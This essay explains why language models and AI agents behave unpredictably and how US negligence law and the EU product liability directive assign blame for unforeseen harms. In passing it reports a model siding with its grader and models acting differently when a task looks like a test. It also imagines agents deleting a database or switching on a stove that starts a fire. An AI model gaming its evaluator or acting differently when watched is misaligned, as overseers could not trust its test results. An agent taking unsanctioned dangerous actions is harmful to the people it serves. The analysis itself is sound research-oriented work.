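Kahneman and colleagues observe that a formula always returns the same output for a given input. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) adds that algorithms do not use mental shortcuts. Scherer starts from almost the same premise, but Sunstein concludes that algorithms can treat people more equally and make fewer errors if they do not reproduce discrimination in their data. Sibony similarly says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that a machine's judgements stay the same as long as the algorithm does. That is true of C-Path, but most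 people experience language models differently.

### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model's output varies mainly because the model is designed to draw each token at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called *temperature* controls the draw. The program in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares them, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, or 69% and 31% after rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 100%.

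At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same output each time it gets the same input. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since it rounds down after each addition, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

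The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up the work. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies the constantly changing server load as the main cause. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at the same time.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the runs matched when the calculations no longer depended on batch size, but full consistency added about 34% overhead. Companies therefore accept this kind of inconsistency in exchange for speed.

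The rounding differences are tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied with batch size. For one small model on competition mathematics, the standard deviation was about 0.003 in a common number format and 0.0007 in a more precise one. A shift this small changes the chosen token only if the top two candidates are almost tied. Even then, replacing "the" with "that" may leave the final answer the same.

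However, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one replacement can send the rest of a long answer in a different direction. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, the chance that an answer of 1,000 tokens contains at least one change is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these hardware effects hardly matter for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1, but are significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so a model is least repeatable when no token is close to certain. The size of the effect was similar across models. The effect on test scores can still be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which accuracy on the same tests, at a temperature of zero, varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

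None of these causes depends on a model searching more widely or lacking human preconceptions. They would make its answers vary even if those answers were all conventional.

### How consistent recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents using these models attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent tried each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the developer allowed it.

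Every model's outcomes were modestly consistent at best, so agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. True consistency is probably somewhat lower than measured, because with only five attempts, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The agents usually took similar kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have several ways to solve a task and do not always use the same one. They did not test this explanation separately, but if it is right, it would partly support Scherer, since a wider range of solutions would directly make behaviour harder to predict.

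Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, though the newest were generally a little more robust. Most models still performed well when the researchers deliberately made some tools fail, although one might expect that to cause more trouble than a change of wording.

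Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to such changes and the quality of the agent's stated confidence. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. The airline tasks are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier, but the researchers could not rule out other differences between the two sets.

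### What people expect after seeing a few answers

Most people who use a model have never run it five times on the same task. They guess what else it can do from what they have seen it get right and wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. The guesses were regular enough that the researchers could predict them with language-processing methods.

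The models did not always match these expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs 9, so using a model pays only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A user sees a strong model solve a difficult legal problem, assumes it can do simple sums, and gives it 100 of them. It gets 85 right, and the user ends up with

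85 − 15 × 9 = −50 points.

A weak model makes such obvious mistakes that the user trusts it with only 10 sums. It gets them all right and earns 10 points. If each mistake lost only 1 point, the strong model would win 70 to 10. The strong model is better at sums than most of its rivals, but its other successes misled the user about how much better.

People also expect a system that can do hard things to manage easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models. But even on the easiest questions, users could not count on even the larger and more heavily trained models to be right, or on themselves to notice when the models were wrong. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*,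 Schellaert says human supervision will not solve the problem because people rely on models too much and miss their errors.

Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked the examples by hand, so these show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

Both studies tested models that are now outdated. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes on the same kinds of question. How people judge what a model can do has probably changed less. Someone who hears that a model has proved the Unique Games Conjecture may well assume that it can change an airline booking without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues' results on airline tasks suggest that this assumption is unsafe, at least for the models they tested. The most common violations in those tasks were incorrect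 charges and refunds.

### Forecasts from confidence and from the demands of a task

Instead of guessing, people can ask the model how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after it finished a task. They measured calibration and *discrimination*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% it got wrong. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, with Claude models among the best. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Because the agents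 gave their confidence only at the end, even reliable confidence ratings would help users more with checking finished work than with deciding what to delegate.

*Benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks) can also make a model look less predictable than it is. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier study found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key. An agent that solved one of these correctly and confidently would look overconfident. When the researchers left out the faulty tasks, measured calibration improved for almost every agent.

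*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question by how much it demands of various general abilities, and uses these ratings, rather than the model's own opinion, to predict whether a given model will succeed. An average score is much less informative, since a model that scores 50% overall gets a forecast of 50% for every question.

In a simple version of this idea, a model with ability *a* answers a question with demand *d* correctly with probability

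1/(1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)).

If *a* is 4, the model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a demand of 2, a 50% chance at 4 and a 12% chance at 6. Its average on a test with equal numbers of each is still 50%, but now the user knows which questions to give it. Even a model with no relevant ability will sometimes guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, so the researchers adjust for this by also rating how hard each answer is to guess.

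The ratings predicted success well on new questions, including ones from tasks and benchmarks that the forecasting system had not seen. This kind of outcome predictability is useful, and people can achieve it without being as capable as the model. For example, someone may be able to judge that a problem requires a lot of specialist knowledge without being able to solve it. However, the method forecasts only whether the model will succeed. The user still doesn't know whether a failure will be harmless or serious, such as a deleted database.

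### Systematic and random errors

Failures are easier to prepare for if they are the same each time. For numerical answers, statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the difference between a system's average answer and the right answer. *Variance* is the average squared distance of its answers from that average. Suppose three systems each answer a question many times, and the right answer is 10.

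| System's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but an observer who has seen one answer from the first can predict the rest of its answers. Averaging many answers gives the right answer for the second system but doesn't make the first more accurate.

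*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls the share in the last column *error-incoherence* and measures it for several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the same split that works with probabilities.

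The clearest result is that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Those with more reasoning were more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

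*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this effect comes from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can justify almost any of them. This is a reasonable objection to a claim about how models work, but it matters less for predicting them, because either explanation should lead us to expect mistakes to be less repeatable after long reasoning.

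### Whether more capable models fail less predictably

The effect of size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights on general knowledge questions. As the models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, so a greater share of their remaining error was random.

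Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when a model's answers vary less, so it is not enough on its own to tell whether a model has become harder to predict. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 2 of each. Incoherence rises from 33% to 50%, but total error falls from 12 to 4 and variance falls from 4 to 2.

One of RobertM's criticisms in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* is that a model with almost no error can count as highly incoherent, and a broken one that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with model size, and that results like these provide almost no evidence about whether a far more capable system would pursue a harmful goal.

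In replies below the post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They accepted that some of their writing had overstated the implications, but maintained that greater capability does not consistently make errors more coherent and that the effect of task length is very robust. The evidence supports this narrower position fairly well, but it does not show that capable models are becoming less predictable overall. A model that fails less often is usually easier to predict, even if its few remaining failures are random.

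Averaging can also reduce random errors, though not systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question. With *n* answers, the variance fell to about 1/*n* of its original size, while the bias stayed the same. Goldberg's average of 29 psychologists had improved on the typical psychologist in the same way. But averaging works only if somebody can collect the answers before acting on any of them, so it cannot help once an agent has taken an irreversible action such as deleting a database.

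The tasks in this study had clear right answers, and the researchers doubted that the training objectives were seriously wrong for them. Where an objective does differ from what its designer wants, they expect the difference to account for a growing share of the remaining error as models improve. The late version of o3 that sided with its grader is an example of this kind of systematic failure. Such errors are easy to predict once someone has found them, but models may behave differently when a task looks like a test, so test results are a weaker guide to their behavior in use.

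## Who is responsible for a result nobody foresaw

A developer can test a system carefully and still miss a failure that later injures someone. The injured person may sue for *negligence*, meaning harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The claim depends partly on *foreseeability*, which is whether a reasonable person in the developer's position should have anticipated the harm. The law does not usually make people pay for freak accidents, because nobody can take precautions against a danger they have no reason to expect.

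### What a reasonable person has to foresee

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines how American courts might handle physical injuries caused by AI agents. An injured person there has to establish five things:

1. The developer had a duty to take care.
2. The developer breached that duty.
3. The injury would not have happened without the breach.
4. The breach and the injury are closely enough connected for liability to be fair, which lawyers call proximate cause.
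5. The person really was injured.

Foreseeability can matter for duty, breach and proximate cause. For breach, courts consider the risk that someone created rather than the exact outcome. Abungu repeats an example in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

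Lawyers often express the test for breach with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Courts rarely have exact figures, but the formula shows why a developer need not foresee how the harm will happen. Suppose a system could start a fire in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of one in a million. Nobody would expect any particular one of them, but the chance of a fire is about one in 1,000. The outcome is foreseeable even though the actions leading to it are not.

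To decide proximate cause, a Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Under this kind of test, courts have found harm foreseeable even after very odd sequences of events. In one case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. In another, a railway collision sent an engine round a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. Abungu warns that an unexpected chain of events can still defeat a claim.

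Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how the two sides describe it. If a machine causes a fire, the injured person will say that anyone could have foreseen a fire, while the developer will say that nobody could have foreseen the precise series of errors that led to it. No rule settles how detailed the description should be, so two courts could reach different conclusions about the same accident.

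### Learning after release as a superseding cause

Scherer also worried that courts might excuse developers because of a *superseding cause*, which is a later event that a court considers enough to free a careless person from liability even though the carelessness helped cause the harm. Suppose a careless driver breaks someone's leg and a tree then falls on the ambulance. The victim was in the ambulance because of the driver, but a court may well decide that the driver is not liable for the injuries from the tree.

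If courts treated what a system encounters after release like the falling tree, its designers might escape liability and the victim might get nothing. Scherer was warning about what courts might do, since hardly any courts had yet set standards for harm caused by AI.

The comparison with the tree is weak because the driver did nothing to make trees fall, whereas a designer who builds a system to learn has set it up so that its experiences change its behaviour. The argument is stronger if an outsider deliberately teaches the system to do harm, but even that may be foreseeable if the system learns from anyone who talks to it. The argument also fits many language models poorly, because their weights stay the same while people use them. Their later experiences are new inputs, and developers can try many kinds of input before release.

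### Whether "we built it to surprise" is a defence

Scherer's point that designers want unexpected solutions draws on the law professor Ryan Calo. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Calo used "emergence" to mean the "unpredictably useful behavior" of robots, and observed that researchers in robotics and AI openly pursue it. A developer might argue in defence that nobody can foresee the actions of a system built to do unforeseen things.

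Saying that a system is unpredictable is a poor answer to a claim of carelessness. Developers who know that a system will act in unplanned ways have more reason to limit what it can do, just as people who know that their dog is unpredictable have more reason to keep it on a lead. But the admission counts against developers only for harms the system could plausibly cause. If a chess program somehow started a fire, the fact that its makers wanted surprising moves would not make the fire foreseeable.

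Jack Balkin, another law professor, wrote in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that some injury is foreseeable whenever anyone introduces a new technology. Each person who might be sued may not be able to foresee how or when it will happen. Foreseeing "some injury" cannot be enough for liability, because ladders and kettles also injure people. It is more useful to ask what kinds of harm a system could do with its particular abilities and permissions. The answer may differ between defendants. For example, a customer who connects a general-purpose model to a stove knows about the connection, but the company that trained the model may not.

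Abungu argues that developers are responsible for much of the unpredictability because it results from their *abstraction choices*, their decisions about what to specify and what to leave out. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the system find the method. They also choose large neural networks over simpler models, such as decision trees, because the networks are more accurate, though harder to interpret. On this view, developers should not escape liability by citing opacity that they accepted in exchange for performance.

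The argument holds for some kinds of unpredictability, such as the variation between identical runs that developers leave in for speed. However, no decision tree can hold a conversation or write a large program, so the developer of a language model cannot switch to a transparent alternative and must instead decide whether to release the model and what to let it control.

A judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care. Courts in Oregon practically presume one, while those in New York look closely at the circumstances. If the judge asks whether the developer could have foreseen the exact failure, the claim may end before a jury hears it. Abungu's main proposal is that judges instead accept that physical injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) is a foreseeable kind of harm. Juries would still decide whether the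 developer had been careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make people more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter later in the case, that compensating victims is also a legitimate aim of liability, and that developers might respond by choosing more transparent designs.

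### What testing would have shown

*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to foresee what an AI system will do. People predict one another by imagining what the other person thinks and wants, and this can mislead them about a machine that only sounds human. Developers can test their systems, so Rane thinks they should be held responsible for what proper testing would have revealed. The paradox is that developers are best able to foresee the harm but have little incentive to look for it.

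One of Rane's examples is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. The system had not learned that people do this. A pedestrian would not expect a driver to make this mistake, but Uber could easily have tested for it. In a later case about Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but the jury found against the company.

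Rane proposes that courts should presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour, or "foreseeably unforeseeable", unless the developer provides evidence otherwise. Thorough published tests would count as evidence, especially if independent evaluators ran them. Developers would then no longer benefit from failing to look for unexpected behaviour. Rane also wants a presumption against using AI wherever its decisions could seriously harm people. This is harder to defend, because even if a system made fewer dangerous mistakes than the people it replaced, the presumption would apply until someone proved it.

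Rane's claim that the main developers publish no such tests is out of date. OpenAI, for instance, has reported misbehaviour by its own agents. Testing also has limits, since researchers found KataGo's weakness only by training another program to look for it. A careful developer might have missed that weakness earlier, but anyone who now relies on a similar system for something important has had a warning. The range of foreseeable failures therefore grows as researchers publish more of them.

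### Liability without fault

Under *strict liability*, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, object to using it just to get around the problem of foreseeability, because they think it would discourage innovation and fit badly with the rest of the law. They propose guarantee funds, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, for victims whose lawsuits are unlikely to succeed.

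The European Union relies on product liability. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if the manufacturer was careful.

Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is almost the opposite of excusing makers because they designed the system to produce surprising results.

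The directive also deals with most of Scherer's worry about later experience. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software it still controls, and the ability to supply updates counts as control.

If continued learning changes a product substantially, the product counts as new under the directive from that moment, and the ten-year period for bringing claims starts again. Unless safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A manufacturer that fails to foresee a change can therefore remain liable for longer.

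A manufacturer still has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. Countries can keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product. Where it remains, courts will again have to decide how precisely to describe the problem. A developer may say that nobody could have found one particular failure among countless possible inputs, while the victim may answer that researchers already knew about failures of that kind.

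The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they only have to show that the defect or the link is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works internally.

The new rules cover products that go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) reports that this was a typo. Older products stay under the previous rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says a later update or substantial modification may bring them under the new ones.

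Each country must also write the directive into its own law. A later update to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as the countries that had done so by August 2026. In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog counted twelve more with draft laws, so the rules may well start late in some countries.

The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed debate over who is responsible when AI agents cause harm, including during testing before commercial release. The product directive may not cover harm during such testing, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc,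 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate rules.

### A fire started by a home assistant

Abungu imagines an AI agent that starts a fire by turning on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. Suppose the agent's objective is to keep the house warm, and it keeps learning after it is sold. It finds that turning on the stove raises the reading on a nearby thermostat, but nobody at the company has considered that it might use the stove for heating. One night the boiler fails, so the agent turns on the stove. A tea towel on top catches fire, and the fire burns the resident.

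In an American negligence case, the company would say it could not have foreseen this use of the stove. The resident would answer that fire is an obvious danger when software controls an unattended stove. Suppose a lock that keeps the stove off until a person confirms costs $2 per home, and a fire causes an average loss of $1 million. The chance of a fire starting in this way is one in 10 million, so *P* × *L* is only $0.10 and the lock seems too expensive. But if the chance of a fire starting in any way is one in 100,000, *P* × *L* is $10, and leaving out the lock was negligent.

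The resident would probably win if the judge accepted that the company had a duty of care. A burn from a stove fire is the kind of injury that the lock should prevent, and the agent's learning is unlikely to count as a superseding cause because the company designed it to learn.

Under the directive, the resident would not have to show that the company should have fitted a lock. People are entitled to expect that a heating assistant will not turn on the stove while they sleep. If the company still controlled the software, it could not escape liability by proving that the agent learned to turn on the stove after the sale. A court might reduce the compensation if leaving the towel on the stove was careless.

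The two systems differ more clearly if the company fitted a lock and tested it properly, but the lock failed because of a flaw that reasonable testing would not have found. The negligence claim would probably fail, but the resident could still win under the directive unless the company proved that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the flaw.

Liability also depends on the kind of damage. If the agent had instead deleted the accounts of the resident's home business, the directive would not cover the loss, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. Abungu's proposal would not cover it either, because it is limited to personal injury. The resident would have to rely on a contract with the company or on other national laws.
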